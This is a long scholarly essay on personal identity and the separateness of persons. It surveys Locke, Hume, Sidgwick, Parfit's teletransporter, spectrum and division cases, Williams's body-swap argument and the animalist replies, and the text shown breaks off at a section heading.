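# Personal identity and the separateness of persons: is the boundary between one self and another real?

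## Persons, identity and what "separate" means

Philosophers who study personal identity ask what it takes to be one person rather than two. Most of their work is about identity over time, such as what makes an adult the same person as a child in an old photograph. A smaller body of work is about whether the boundary between people alive at the same time marks a deep division in reality, a shallow one, or none. The answer matters outside metaphysics because people rely on this boundary when they decide what to do and what is fair. They save for their own old age but not for a stranger's, and they think it fair for someone to suffer now for her own later benefit but not for somebody else's. Philosophers use the phrase "separateness of persons" to mean that people are distinct subjects with distinct lives, and that this limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

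### One thing, or two things exactly alike

"Same" has two meanings in English. Two new coins from one mint are the same in the sense that nobody could tell them apart, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has only to itself, and a thing can change a great deal while remaining numerically the same. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), a woman of fifty differs enormously from a girl of ten and may still be that girl. Everyday remarks such as "She's a different person since the accident" blur the two meanings, because they describe a change in character but only make sense if one woman lived through the accident.

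Numerical identity is also transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C. One thing can therefore never be two things, however closely it resembles them or however much it has passed on to them. Resemblance, memory and influence, by contrast, come in degrees and can link one person to several. Many puzzles about persons arise because people explain identity, which is all-or-nothing, in terms of these relations.

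The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates two questions: who has survived from one time to another (the persistence question), and how many people there are at a single moment (the population question). Answering the population question also requires explaining what makes a number such as eight billion correct. The obvious method is to count human bodies, but some philosophers reject it for patients whose surgeons have cut the main connections between the brain's hemispheres. A related notion is the unity of consciousness, the way experiences at one time come together as parts of a single experience. A patient in a dentist's chair, for example, feels the drill, hears it and sees the lamp all in one experience.

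"Person", "self" and "subject" also mean different things. A subject of experience is anything that has experiences, so a mouse in pain is one. A person is usually defined more narrowly, following the English philosopher John Locke, as "a thinking intelligent being" that can reflect and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. Some writers use "self" to mean a person, and others use it to mean an unchanging inner owner of experiences. When philosophers argue over whether the self exists, they nearly always mean the inner owner.

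### Two toothaches

Ana and Ben each have a toothache, and the two aches feel exactly alike. Neither feels the other's ache, and no single experience contains both. All sides can agree on this much, but they dispute which of three further claims to add.

The counting claim is that Ana and Ben, who each have a toothache, are two subjects. The depth claim is that the boundary between them is deep and all-or-nothing, meaning that any future toothache will be either wholly Ana's or not hers at all, and that which it is depends on more than the links of memory, character and body that tie her to her future. The moral claim is that the boundary matters morally. Ana comes out ahead if the dentist hurts her today to save her from something worse next month, but she isn't compensated if the dentist hurts her to save Ben.

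People tend to assert all three claims together, and the usual argument runs from depth to morality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* puts it, maximising the good within a life affects one metaphysical unit, while maximising across lives affects several. But one can accept some of the claims and deny others. The British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted the counting claim and denied the depth claim. A strict utilitarian can accept both of those and deny the moral claim, on the ground that an ache is equally bad whoever has it. One can also deny the depth claim and keep the moral claim. A national border is shallow, since it was set by treaty and could have been set elsewhere, yet an army that crosses it still does wrong. A few philosophers deny the counting claim. They hold that one subject has both aches and does not notice because the two experiences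 never join.

The counting claim also depends on what counts as a subject. Galen Strawson, in *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience...*, distinguishes three uses of the word. A "thick" subject is the whole human being, a "traditional" subject is an inner something that lasts through dreamless sleep, and a "thin" subject exists only while it is having experience. Strawson offers an empirical bet that human thin subjects last three seconds at most. If he is right, the waiting room holds far more than two thin subjects over an hour, and the line between Ana and Ben is one of thousands, most of which fall within Ana or within Ben. So the counting claim can be true without supporting the ordinary belief behind it.

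### Locke, Hume and Sidgwick

The modern debate starts with a chapter, *Of Identity and Diversity*, that Locke added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke's advice was to ask "same what?" An oak stays the same oak through a complete change of matter because one organised life continues in it, and a man, considered as an animal, stays the same man in the same way. A person is a different kind of thing, and Locke argued the point with a story. The soul of a prince, carrying the prince's memories, enters the body of a cobbler. The result is the same person as the prince, accountable for the prince's deeds, though everyone else would take him for the same old cobbler. Nor does the soul do the work. Suppose a man has the very soul that once belonged to Nestor at Troy, and recalls nothing Nestor did. He has no more stake in Nestor's actions than in any other man's. What carries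 the person is consciousness, which most readers take to mean memory, and Locke thought that concern for oneself and liability to punishment reach exactly as far as it does. (Historians still dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, whether he meant to explain what makes someone the same person or only how we judge it.)

Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic, argued in 1785 that Locke's memory test leads to a contradiction. An old general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general has forgotten the apples. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. This is impossible because identity is transitive. Later philosophers repaired the test by linking memories in overlapping chains. Joseph Butler, an English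 bishop, had already objected in 1736 that memory presupposes identity and so cannot create it, since a person can remember only what happened to that same person. Both critics also argued from ethics that Locke's view is absurd, because it implies that nobody is answerable for what they did yesterday or has any interest in what happens to them tomorrow. Philosophers still disagree about whether ethical objections should be able to rule out a metaphysical theory.

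Three years after Butler, David Hume accepted much of what Butler had thought absurd. In *Of Personal Identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume reported that when he looked inward for a self, he found only perceptions such as heat, cold, love, hatred and pain. He wrote, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception." He concluded that the mind is a bundle of constantly changing perceptions. It is neither one simple thing at a time nor one lasting thing across time, and no inner self owns the perceptions. He thought people believe in lasting selves because the imagination moves easily along a series of related items and mistakes the series for a single object, as when a man hears a noise stop and start again and says it is the same noise.

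Hume's failure to find an owner of his perceptions by introspection does not show that there is none. He partly conceded this, allowing that someone else might perceive "something simple and continued" within themselves. He also held that perceptions could exist without anything to support them. Strawson disagrees, arguing that experience is always experience for someone or something, and that if there could be pain without a sufferer, there would be no point in stopping it.

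Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, saw that Hume's view of the self raises a problem for egoism. The egoist asks why anyone should give up his own happiness for another's. Sidgwick replied that one may equally ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. If the "I" is a fiction and there is only a series of feelings, why should one part of the series care more about another part of it than about a different series? Someone could respond by caring more about others, or by caring less about his own old age. Sidgwick did not press the question, and he did not accept Hume's premise. At the end of the book he called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and for that reason could not see how to prove the egoist wrong. He did think that anyone who calls his own happiness good from the point of view of the universe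 must say the same of everyone else's, but an egoist who says only that it is good *for him* escapes this argument.

### What an illusion would be

Hume called the identity of the mind "fictitious", and later writers often call the self an illusion. This can mean that there is no self, just as there is no water in a mirage. It can also mean that the self exists but is not as it seems, like the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure, which are equal but look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends.

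Some philosophers think the inner self is a mirage. As Thomas Nagel describes this view in *The I in Me*, his review of a book by Strawson in the London Review of Books, people misunderstand how the word "I" works and invent an inner thing for it to name, when it simply refers to the human being who is speaking. On this view, Ana the human being still has a toothache and Ben still doesn't feel it, so the counting claim still holds. Only someone who also denied that human beings are subjects would have to accept an ache that nobody feels.

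Susan Blackmore (2001), in *What you see may not be what you get*, uses "illusion" in the other sense, as "something that exists, but is not what it seems". The evidence comes largely from change blindness. In one experiment, while a student was giving a stranger directions, two men carried a door between them and a second stranger took the first one's place behind it. Most of the time the student carried on without noticing. This is good evidence that people overestimate how much of a scene they hold in mind, but much weaker evidence about the self, since a lasting observer could be just as inattentive. Blackmore's example of a distracted driver on a familiar route is more relevant to the self. Blackmore suggests that if something brings the driver's attention back partway, the brain only then puts together, from memory, a story of what the driver was just experiencing, and the observing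 self appears along with the story.

Writers who agree that the self is not as it seems can disagree about which of its apparent features is false. For Hume, it was unity and endurance. For Miri Albahari, in *The two-tiered illusion of self* (2004), it is independence, because the self seems to be an independent thing that thinks the thoughts, but its existence depends on them. Views of this kind challenge the depth claim but are easily compatible with Ana and Ben being two persons.

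### The candidate answers

What makes Thursday's Ana the same person as Monday's, and a different person from Ben? One old answer is an immaterial soul. A more cautious answer is a "further fact" beyond every physical and psychological link, without a commitment to what that fact is. Either would make the boundary between persons deep, but Locke's Nestor case is awkward for anyone who thinks that sharing a soul is enough to give a person a stake in someone's life.

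Animalists hold that Ana is a living human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. This fits the ordinary belief that she was once a foetus. It also implies that if surgeons moved her brain into another head, she would stay behind with an empty skull, which most people find hard to believe.

Psychological-continuity theorists think Ana goes with her brain, because a person lasts as long as the right chains of memory, belief, intention and character do. Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of this view. A persistent problem for it is that the animal in Ana's chair seems to be thinking too, so if she is not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair.

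Bundle theorists follow Hume, and Buddhist philosophers reached a related no-self doctrine many centuries before him. For them, only a series of connected events lasts from Monday to Thursday, and "Ana" is a convenient name for that series. The contemporary philosophers Arnold Zuboff and Daniel Kolak argue that a single subject has every experience, including Ana's and Ben's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on what we are, or even a dominant view.

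In *I Am You* (2004), Kolak named three families of views about personal identity. Closed individualism, which believers in souls and most animalists hold, is the view that each person is a distinct, lasting subject. Empty individualism, which bundle theorists hold, is the view that there is no lasting subject. Open individualism, Kolak's own view, is that there is one subject in everyone. Psychological-continuity theorists may be closed or empty individualists, depending on whether they think chains of psychological connections make up a lasting subject or only substitute for one.

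The names are useful for sorting conclusions, but the narrow sound of "closed" and the generous sound of "open" are not evidence for or against either view. A good argument against closed individualism would not establish open individualism, because empty individualism could still be true. The labels also don't specify how deep the boundary between persons is. Two closed individualists can agree that Ana and Ben are distinct, lasting subjects, while one thinks the boundary between them is a basic feature of the world and the other thinks it is only a lack of memory links.

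## Copying and gradual replacement: the teletransporter and the Combined Spectrum

Ordinary life never tests the depth claim. Ana's brain, body, memories and character all reach Thursday together, so a believer in souls, an animalist and a follower of Locke will agree that she is the person in the dentist's chair, though they disagree about what makes it her. Their theories imply different answers only when brain, body and memory are separated. Medical cases rarely separate them cleanly, so philosophers invent cases that do. The best known are in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which uses them to attack the depth claim.

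### The traveller and his replica

Parfit's narrator steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a machine there builds an identical brain and body from new matter, including the cut from that morning's shave. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button, has the traveller's character and plans, and loves the traveller's wife.

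Readers of science fiction disagree about whether the traveller reached Mars or died in the cubicle. Their disagreement is useful because all of his psychology arrives on Mars and none of his matter does. Those who think he arrived believe that psychological continuity is enough for survival, even when a radio signal carries it, while those who think he died believe that survival requires the same brain, the same living body, or perhaps a soul that the signal left behind.

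Parfit's Branch-Line Case takes place years later, when the traveller presses the button and stays where he is. The attendant explains that a new scanner copies people without destroying them, and that in an hour the traveller can talk to himself on Mars by intercom. Then a man in a white coat tells him that the scanner damages hearts and that he will die within days. His replica appears on a screen and promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book.

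When the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing, so there are two men, however alike they are. Many readers also conclude that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. Parfit agrees that there are two men, but he thinks that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. He uses the Branch-Line Case to test the belief that a person has reason for special concern about a future life only if that life will be his own.

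Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, defends this with Parfit's own comparison to a sleeping pill. The pill leaves someone awake for an hour and then wipes out the memory of the second half of it. During that half-hour the pill-taker is in much the same position as the man on Earth, because the person who wakes up tomorrow will carry on from an earlier point and remember nothing of now. Few people would spend the half-hour grieving. The comparison is a good one as far as memory goes, but the brain that falls asleep after the pill is also the brain that wakes up, and anyone who thinks the traveller died in the cubicle will say that this is the difference that counts. (Parfit's main argument about value uses another case, in which one person has two successors.)

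### Relation R

Parfit's *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, the chapter that opens with the teletransporter, describes the psychological relations between the traveller and the replica. Psychological connectedness is the holding of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention formed last week, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. It comes in degrees, from a single link to many thousands. Parfit calls it strong when someone has at least half as many links to the day before as almost everybody normally has. Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Reid's old general has no strong connection to the boy who stole the apples, but is psychologically continuous with him through the young officer.

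Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological theory of identity by the causes they allow. The narrow version allows only the normal cause, which in practice means the survival of enough of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause at all. The replica is therefore the traveller on the wide version and somebody else on the narrow one. Parfit thinks the choice matters little. An artificial eye might one day give a blind man the same visual experiences as a natural one, and people could argue over whether he really sees, but what he has would be just as good as seeing. Parfit therefore accepts Relation R with any cause as an account of what matters in survival. He wavered on identity. Andrea Sauchelli, introducing this part of Parfit's book,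 writes that Parfit withdrew his support for the wide version in a note of 1985 and by 1987 thought there was no need to choose.

One person cannot be identical to two people, so a psychological theory of identity has to require that the chain of continuity not branch. *Parfit on Division* describes a difficulty that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson found with this requirement. If a scanner copies a woman called Nancy without harming her, the chain branches. The theory then implies that neither successor is Nancy and that she has ceased to exist, even though a woman with Nancy's brain and body walks out of the cubicle. A theorist can avoid this result by counting only continuity that has its normal cause, which excludes the replica's memories. But that gives the brain a role in identity that the teletransporter case had seemed to rule out.

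Parfit also had to answer Butler's objection that memory presupposes identity, and he did so with Sydney Shoemaker's notion of quasi-memory. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on it in the right way. Suppose surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, now seems to remember a lightning strike on a bell-tower in Venice, which Paul once saw. She can know part of what that day was like for Paul without thinking that she was there. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. A theorist can build chains of quasi-memories without first assuming that the person who remembers an experience is the person who had it, which answers the charge of circularity.

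### Reductionism, and one claim withdrawn

Parfit calls his general position reductionism. Its main claims are:

1. A person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about physical continuity, psychological continuity, or both.
2. One can describe those facts without presupposing this person's identity, and without saying that a person has the experiences in question.
3. For a person to exist is nothing more than for there to be a brain and body, together with a connected series of physical and mental events.
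4. Though persons exist, one could describe reality completely without claiming that they do.

Non-reductionists think that identity involves more than physical and psychological continuity. Most take a person to be a separately existing thing, such as a soul. Some deny this but still think that identity is a further fact beyond these continuities. Parfit considers this position indefensible because he cannot see what the further fact would consist in.

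None of the four claims means that persons are unreal. Parfit compares persons to nations. France exists, but its existence involves nothing beyond its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. He also gives the example of a club that stops meeting, after which some of its members start one with the same name and rules years later. If the old club had no rule for such cases, there may be no answer to whether the new club is the same one, even though everyone knows who met, when, and under what rules. Parfit calls such a question "empty", because its different answers would only describe the same events differently. If reductionism is true, "Will that person be me?" is sometimes empty too.

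In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) called the fourth claim a mistake and credited Quassim Cassam with the refutation. Nobody can give the full content of a thought about oneself, such as "I am cold", without mentioning the person it is about, so a description of the world that left persons out would leave out part of what people think. Parfit argued that the other claims are still true. Describing the thought "That is my audio system" also requires mentioning the system, but nobody concludes that an audio system is anything over and above its components working together.

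This seems right, but by withdrawing the fourth claim he lost his most vivid way of explaining how shallow the facts about persons are. He then suggested, more modestly, that there could perhaps be thinkers much like us who had no concept of a person and regarded thoughts as simply occurring, and that their picture of the world might be no worse than ours. John McDowell, one of the critics he was answering, doubts that we can conceive of thinking without a thinker in the way we can conceive of rain without a rainer.

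### Williams's torture chamber

The most awkward case for a psychological theory predates the teletransporter. "The Self and the Future" (1970), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, describes one procedure in two ways. In the first description, a machine gives A's memories and character to B's body and B's to A's. Beforehand, A and B learn that one body will then receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and each must choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body gets which. A would be wise to choose the money for B's body. If that happens, the person in B's body will remember making the choice and be delighted. A and B seem to have swapped bodies.

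Now suppose someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that just before the torture he will erase your memories. Then he says he will also change your character and give you memories of a life nobody lived, or instead, memories that fit a real person living elsewhere. He may add that he will copy these from that person's brain, and that this person will receive yours. Your fear seems reasonable at every stage, and going mad before the torture seems like one more thing to dread. Yet this is the same procedure as in the first description, told to A alone, and now it seems obvious that A stays with A's body.

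Parfit retells Williams's case with a patient who is already in agony when a surgeon starts to flip switches, and who ends up believing that he is Napoleon. The pain might absorb him so completely that he would not notice losing his memories. Someone could object that a chain of short-term memories still runs through the pain, so Parfit adds a moment of unconsciousness to break it. Parfit admits that the argument seems to refute the psychological theory. Williams favoured the bodily view of identity, but allowed that he might "perhaps" be wrong and asked someone to show him where.

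The second description may beg the question by saying "you" at every step. Williams could reply that the first is just as slanted, since its neat exchange between two people makes it natural to think of them as changing places. Both complaints have some force. If the same events produce opposite convictions depending on who hears about them and in what order, at least one of the convictions is wrong, and how strongly people hold them doesn't help us tell which.

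### From Parfit to Garbo

Parfit responded by turning Williams's single operation into a long series of operations, each almost the same as the next. In this Psychological Spectrum, the surgeon flips one switch in the first case, two in the second, and so on until all are flipped. Flipping one switch removes a few memories, supplies a few of Napoleon's, and makes the patient slightly more bad-tempered, which is too small a change to end anyone's existence. If no single switch can determine whether the patient survives, the patient survives all of them, and psychological continuity is unnecessary for survival.

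The same reasoning counts against the view that survival requires physical continuity. In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace 1%, 50% or 99% of the cells in someone's brain and body with exact duplicates. At the far end, they destroy the original brain and body and build a replica out of new matter, as the teletransporter does. The person who wakes up is psychologically the same in every case. Again the least implausible answer seems to be that the patient survives throughout, so physical continuity appears unnecessary. A tempting compromise is that either physical or psychological continuity is enough.

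The Combined Spectrum rules out that compromise by reducing physical and psychological continuity together. Scientists have a record of the state of every cell in Greta Garbo's body when she was thirty. In the first operation they do nothing. In the next they replace a few of Parfit's cells with cells modelled on hers. The man who wakes up has lost a few memories, seems to remember some moments from Garbo's life, enjoys acting, and has eyes a little more like hers. Further along he has fewer of Parfit's memories and habits and more of Garbo's, in a body that is partly his and partly modelled on hers. Near the far end, the person who wakes up is a woman like Garbo in nearly every respect, but with a few of Parfit's original cells, a few of his habits and some apparent memories of his past. In the last operation the scientists destroy Parfit and use new matter to make a replica of Garbo with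 no physical or psychological connection to him.

It seems absurd to say that Parfit survives every operation in this row, although that answer worked for the other two. A philosopher who believes, as Zuboff does, that all experience has a single subject could still give it. Otherwise, two answers remain to the question of which operations he survives.

One possibility is that there is a sharp borderline, where losing a few more cells and one more habit turns an operation that Parfit survives into one that kills him. It is hard to believe that life and death could depend on so little. The line would also be impossible to find. Performing the operations would not reveal it, because although the patient would stop claiming to be Parfit at some point in the series, a person's opinion about who she is proves nothing in cases like these.

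Parfit gives the other answer, that in the middle of the row "Will that person be me?" is an empty question. Anyone who knows which cells will be replaced, and which memories and traits will be lost with them, knows everything there is to know. He concedes that this is very hard to accept. If the person who wakes up from a middle operation will be in agony, it seems that the agony must either be mine or not be mine. The reductionist can't say that it will be partly mine, either. In *A Response*, part of a 1987 exchange, Parfit agreed with the Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne that this makes no sense, since whoever is in agony will feel all of it. But he thinks the sharp borderline is even harder to believe.

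The Combined Spectrum casts doubt on the depth claim, because a boundary that can fade gradually does not look like one of the basic divisions of the world. It gives no reason to think that persons do not exist, and Parfit does not use it that way. A vague concept can apply to real things. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap and one grain does not, and although we can't tell where the change comes, nobody concludes that heaps are imaginary. The Combined Spectrum also does not blur the line between Ana and Ben, who are as far apart as the two ends of the row.

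Some philosophers of vagueness, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that even "heap" has an exact cut-off that nobody can know. If they are right, "same person" has one too, and Parfit's incredulity about sharp borderlines is a much weaker reason to reject them. But the border around a person would then be exact in the way a heap's is, which is not what people mean when they say that a future pain must be either theirs or someone else's. Parfit similarly argues that if someone simply decides to draw a line halfway along the row, that arbitrary line cannot justify treating the operation on one side as survival and the next one as death.

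### Are fanciful cases evidence?

The American logician W. V. Quine complained that people who ask what sameness of person requires in science fiction assume that words have a logical force beyond what past needs have given them. People developed the term "same person" for creatures who do not divide, fuse or get rebuilt on Mars, and its meaning may not settle what to say about those who do. Parfit replied that he was studying beliefs rather than words. People who imagine the teletransporter feel sure that there is a fact about whether they would wake up, and their certainty shows what they believe about themselves in ordinary life too.

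Parfit distinguished cases that break the laws of nature from cases that are only technically impossible, and placed the Combined Spectrum in the second group. Even a case that breaks natural laws can be worth considering, as when Einstein asked what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light. Cases at the near end of the Physical Spectrum already exist, since surgeons had transplanted brain tissue between mammals before Parfit wrote.

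Parfit's reply supports only half of his argument. Imaginary cases are a fair way to find out that people believe in an all-or-nothing self, but he needs something else to show that the belief is false. In the Combined Spectrum he relies partly on readers finding it incredible that a few cells could mark the borderline. That is also a reaction to an impossible case, and Williams had shown how easily such reactions can be reversed. The argument also assumes that memory and character depend on the states of brain cells and can fade by degrees, and brain damage and mental illness give good evidence for both, which is better support. In the 1987 exchange Parfit himself said that philosophical arguments could settle the question only in part, and that the rest was a matter of observable fact.

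### What a soul would explain

Believers in souls can accept every step of the Combined Spectrum and still say what would differ at the borderline, a question others struggle to answer. The difference would be that the soul had departed, and the few extra cells would only trigger its departure, as one more gram can tip a balance. Nobody could detect the moment, but that is not a strong objection, since countless facts about the past will never be recovered either. Swinburne defends a view of this kind. He holds that continuity of body and mind is evidence of who someone is, often excellent evidence, but that identity does not consist in it. Even a complete list of the continuities would leave open who will feel a future pain. If he were right, we would expect people to be convinced that a future agony must be either wholly theirs or not theirs at all, a conviction that reductionists have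 to explain away.

Parfit agrees that souls would make identity all-or-nothing, and he thinks the view that we have them might have been true. He describes evidence that could have supported it. In his imagined case, a Japanese woman claims to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, and says that before his last battle the warrior buried a bracelet, shaped like two fighting dragons, beside a certain megalith. Archaeologists dig there and find the bracelet in ground that nobody has disturbed for 2,000 years. If cases like this turned up all over the world, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memories. If brain damage always either left a person wholly intact or produced a complete stranger, we might also conclude that this something is all-or-nothing. The evidence we have counts against both conclusions.

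A defender can retreat to a soul that carries neither memory nor character. No evidence counts against such a soul, but Locke and Kant saw that one soul could then hand everything over to another without anyone noticing. A reader might cease to exist halfway down this page and a new subject might finish it. Chappell goes further than Parfit and thinks that even proof of reincarnation would not establish a deep fact of identity, since it would show only that memories have a second kind of vehicle. That seems too strong if the vehicle were indivisible, but it brings out a drawback of the retreat. What makes someone the person she is would have nothing to do with anything she could notice.

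Parfit's argument against non-reductionists is also probably less decisive than he supposes. *Parfit on Division* questions why a non-reductionist must deny that identity can be indeterminate. Parfit allows that someone could be a non-reductionist and accept indeterminate identity, but remarks that few people hold both views. That is true, probably because the main attraction of non-reductionism was an all-or-nothing self.

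### The animal in the chair

Animalists think the whole discussion started in the wrong place. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) argues that anyone who denies that we are animals must say that there are no human animals, that human animals cannot think, or that we are not the things doing the thinking where we are. The first two claims seem plainly false. The third leads back to the two thinkers in Ana's chair, and it is unclear how she could know which of them she was.

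If we are animals, the teletransporter kills its passengers, and Williams's prisoner is right to be afraid. In the Combined Spectrum, the animal ceases to exist somewhere before Garbo, perhaps at no exact point, since animals are as vague as other material things. Animalists therefore disagree with Parfit about what we are but can agree with him that the boundary between selves is shallow.

Animalism is weakest on cases involving the brain. One is the transplant, in which animalists hold that Ana stays behind when her brain is moved. Another is a brain that surgeons remove and keep alive in a vat. It would presumably go on thinking, so it would be a person, but it would not be an animal. Animalists must then explain where this person came from. If she was inside the skull all along, then every human head contains a person besides the animal. If she was not, the surgeons created a person by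 cutting tissue away.

In 2012 Parfit offered a solution, arguing that each of us is the conscious, thinking, controlling part of a human being, not the whole human being. An animal digests its food by having a stomach that digests it, and nobody worries that there are two digesters. In the same way, the animal thinks only by having a part that thinks, and that part is the person. If surgeons move the brain, the person goes with it. Parfit added that "I" can refer either to the thinking part or to the whole animal.

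Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, grants that this would solve several hard problems, but asks which part of the animal is the thinking part. If an animal is not a true thinker because its feet play no direct role in thought, then by the same rule only part of the animal truly walks. That part presumably excludes the toenails, and there is no principled way to draw even a rough boundary around it. The rule also divides the thinker. Different neurons are at work when someone pictures a face and when he tries to recall a name, so the rule yields one thing that only imagines, another that only remembers, and nothing that does both.

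Parfit also has trouble saying what happens to the thinking part. A brain exists before birth, before it can support thought, and it can end up in a jar of formaldehyde. If I am my brain, the same is true of me, which no psychological theory of identity allows. Suppose instead that I am a "functioning brain", which shares its matter with the brain but stops existing when thought stops. Olson asks why we shouldn't then also believe in a waking brain, which stops existing every night, or a sober one. Each would think my thoughts, so there would be far more thinkers in my chair than the animalist complained of. Olson suggests that Parfit could give up the psychological theory and say that we are brains. That might have suited Parfit better than it sounds, since he never thought identity was what mattered.

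The debate remains unresolved. *Who Doesn't Have a Problem of Too Many Thinkers?* describes dualists as ready to say that every materialist account has the same problem. More recently, Cleeveley (2024) has argued that "I" is ambiguous, so that on one reading I am an animal and on another I am a person in Locke's sense, but I am not two things on any reading. Cleeveley accepts that there are then, in a sense, at least two thinkers in one place, but denies that this leaves anyone wondering which of them he is. If that is right, the traveller's question about Mars may have more than one correct answer. The animal certainly died in the cubicle, but whether the person arrived still depends on whether a radio signal is the right kind of cause.

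## Division: one person with two successors

Parfit (1995), in *Interview with Derek Parfit*, credited a book by David Wiggins with making him a philosopher. The book described an operation in which surgeons divide a brain and give each half a new body. Until then Parfit had studied only modern history.

Parfit made Wiggins's operation his main argument that identity is not what matters in survival. He meant that a person's reason for special concern about someone in the future does not come from being that person. The teletransporter alone could not establish this, because people who think the traveller died in the cubicle can blame the radio signal. Division involves no signal, and both successors have living tissue from the original brain, so the psychological links that make up Relation R hold with their normal cause.

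### My Division

In the version Parfit calls My Division, the narrator is an identical triplet. An accident has fatally injured his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two men wake up, and philosophers usually call them Lefty and Righty. Each believes he is the narrator, seems to remember the narrator's life and has his character.

People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere, though some had to relearn speech or the control of a hand. Parfit assumes that either of the narrator's hemispheres could do everything on its own. He concedes that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it, but calls this a technical obstacle. He thinks the part of the case that might have been impossible in principle, one stream of consciousness becoming two, has already happened in patients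 whose surgeons cut the connections between the hemispheres.

Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, compares this operation, the Double Case, with a Single Case in which only one half of the brain survives. The argument runs as follows:

1. If surgeons transplant one half of my brain and the other half is lost, the person who wakes up is me, and my relation to him contains what matters in survival.
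2. If they transplant both halves, two different people wake up.
3. I cannot be identical to both, since they are not identical to each other. Nothing could make me one rather than the other, so I am neither.
4. My relation to each of them is, in itself, the same as my relation to the lone survivor in the Single Case.
5. Whether a relation to a future person contains what matters depends on the relation itself, and not on whether I have the same relation to somebody else.
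6. So my relation to each of them contains what matters, and a double success is not as bad as death.
7. Therefore identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit reaches the first premise in two steps. First, most people think that Ana would go with her brain if surgeons moved it to another body. Second, a person can survive with half a brain. Animalists reject the first step. In his 1971 article, Parfit grants that people who reject it are making no mistake and that he would need a different case to persuade them.

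### Does it matter that there are two?

Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit's argument assumes its own conclusion, that Relation R is what matters. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993), Parfit replied that he had relied on the Single Case. Everyone who accepts that the lone survivor would be me already thinks that my relation to him is good enough, and I have that same relation to Lefty. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that Righty's existence can't make this relation less than good enough.

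Parfit expresses this as PI = R + U, where personal identity (PI) is Relation R plus uniqueness (U), the fact that R holds between me and only one future person. Division removes U and leaves R, so a reductionist who regards division as no better than death must hold that R is worthless without U. Parfit compares this reductionist to a man who regards taking a drug that would double his remaining years as death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time as the others.

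The value of some things depends on being the only one to get them. A gold medal would mean little if every runner got one, and a sole heir loses half the estate when a second heir turns up. Parfit needs only the claim that survival is different. Suppose the narrator is frightened to learn that Lefty will wake up in agony. It would be odd for the narrator to be relieved that Righty will wake up too, since that doesn't make Lefty's agony any milder or change anything that connects the narrator to Lefty.

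Parfit also uses an analogy to explain why people value identity. In his imagined community, every birth produces twins, and children who lose their twin suffer psychological damage, so parents believe it matters greatly that each child has a twin. Then some couples start having triplets. None of these children has a twin, but it would be silly to call that a disaster, because what mattered all along was having at least one sibling.

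He accepts that uniqueness can make a difference. It might be uncanny to live in a world with someone exactly like oneself. Lefty and Righty would both want to write the narrator's book, which would be pointless, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But a man who wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher could have one successor for each career. These considerations bear on whether the two lives would be good, which is a different question from why the narrator should care about them as he cares about his own. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman complains that Parfit uses the phrase "what matters in survival" for several such questions without separating them. Parfit did distinguish two senses of the phrase in 1995, but he thought they give the same answer in these examples.

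### Surviving as one of the two

A believer in souls can reject the claim that the narrator has the same relation to both men. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that "Will I be Lefty?" has a definite answer, yes or no, even if every ordinary way of telling fails. If the narrator's soul goes to Righty, his relation to Righty includes a further fact that his relation to Lefty lacks. There would be no reason for the soul to go to one body rather than the other, but it might go to one at random, as physicists say some particle events happen at random.

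Nobody could find out which man was the narrator. Each would claim to be him, and even the one who was right could not trust his conviction, because he would know that the other man felt just as certain. Parfit takes this as a sign that there is nothing to find out. Without a soul or something like it, he asks, what would make it true that the narrator woke up as Righty? A defender of souls might reply that only one of the two would continue the narrator's mental life. Parfit answers by returning to the split-brain patients, in whom he thinks two streams of consciousness both continue an earlier single one.

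His conclusion therefore depends on his earlier case against souls. He grants that, if souls existed, the narrator might reasonably hope that Lefty would die soon, since Lefty would falsely claim to be him and would be a rival for the woman he loves.

### Surviving as both

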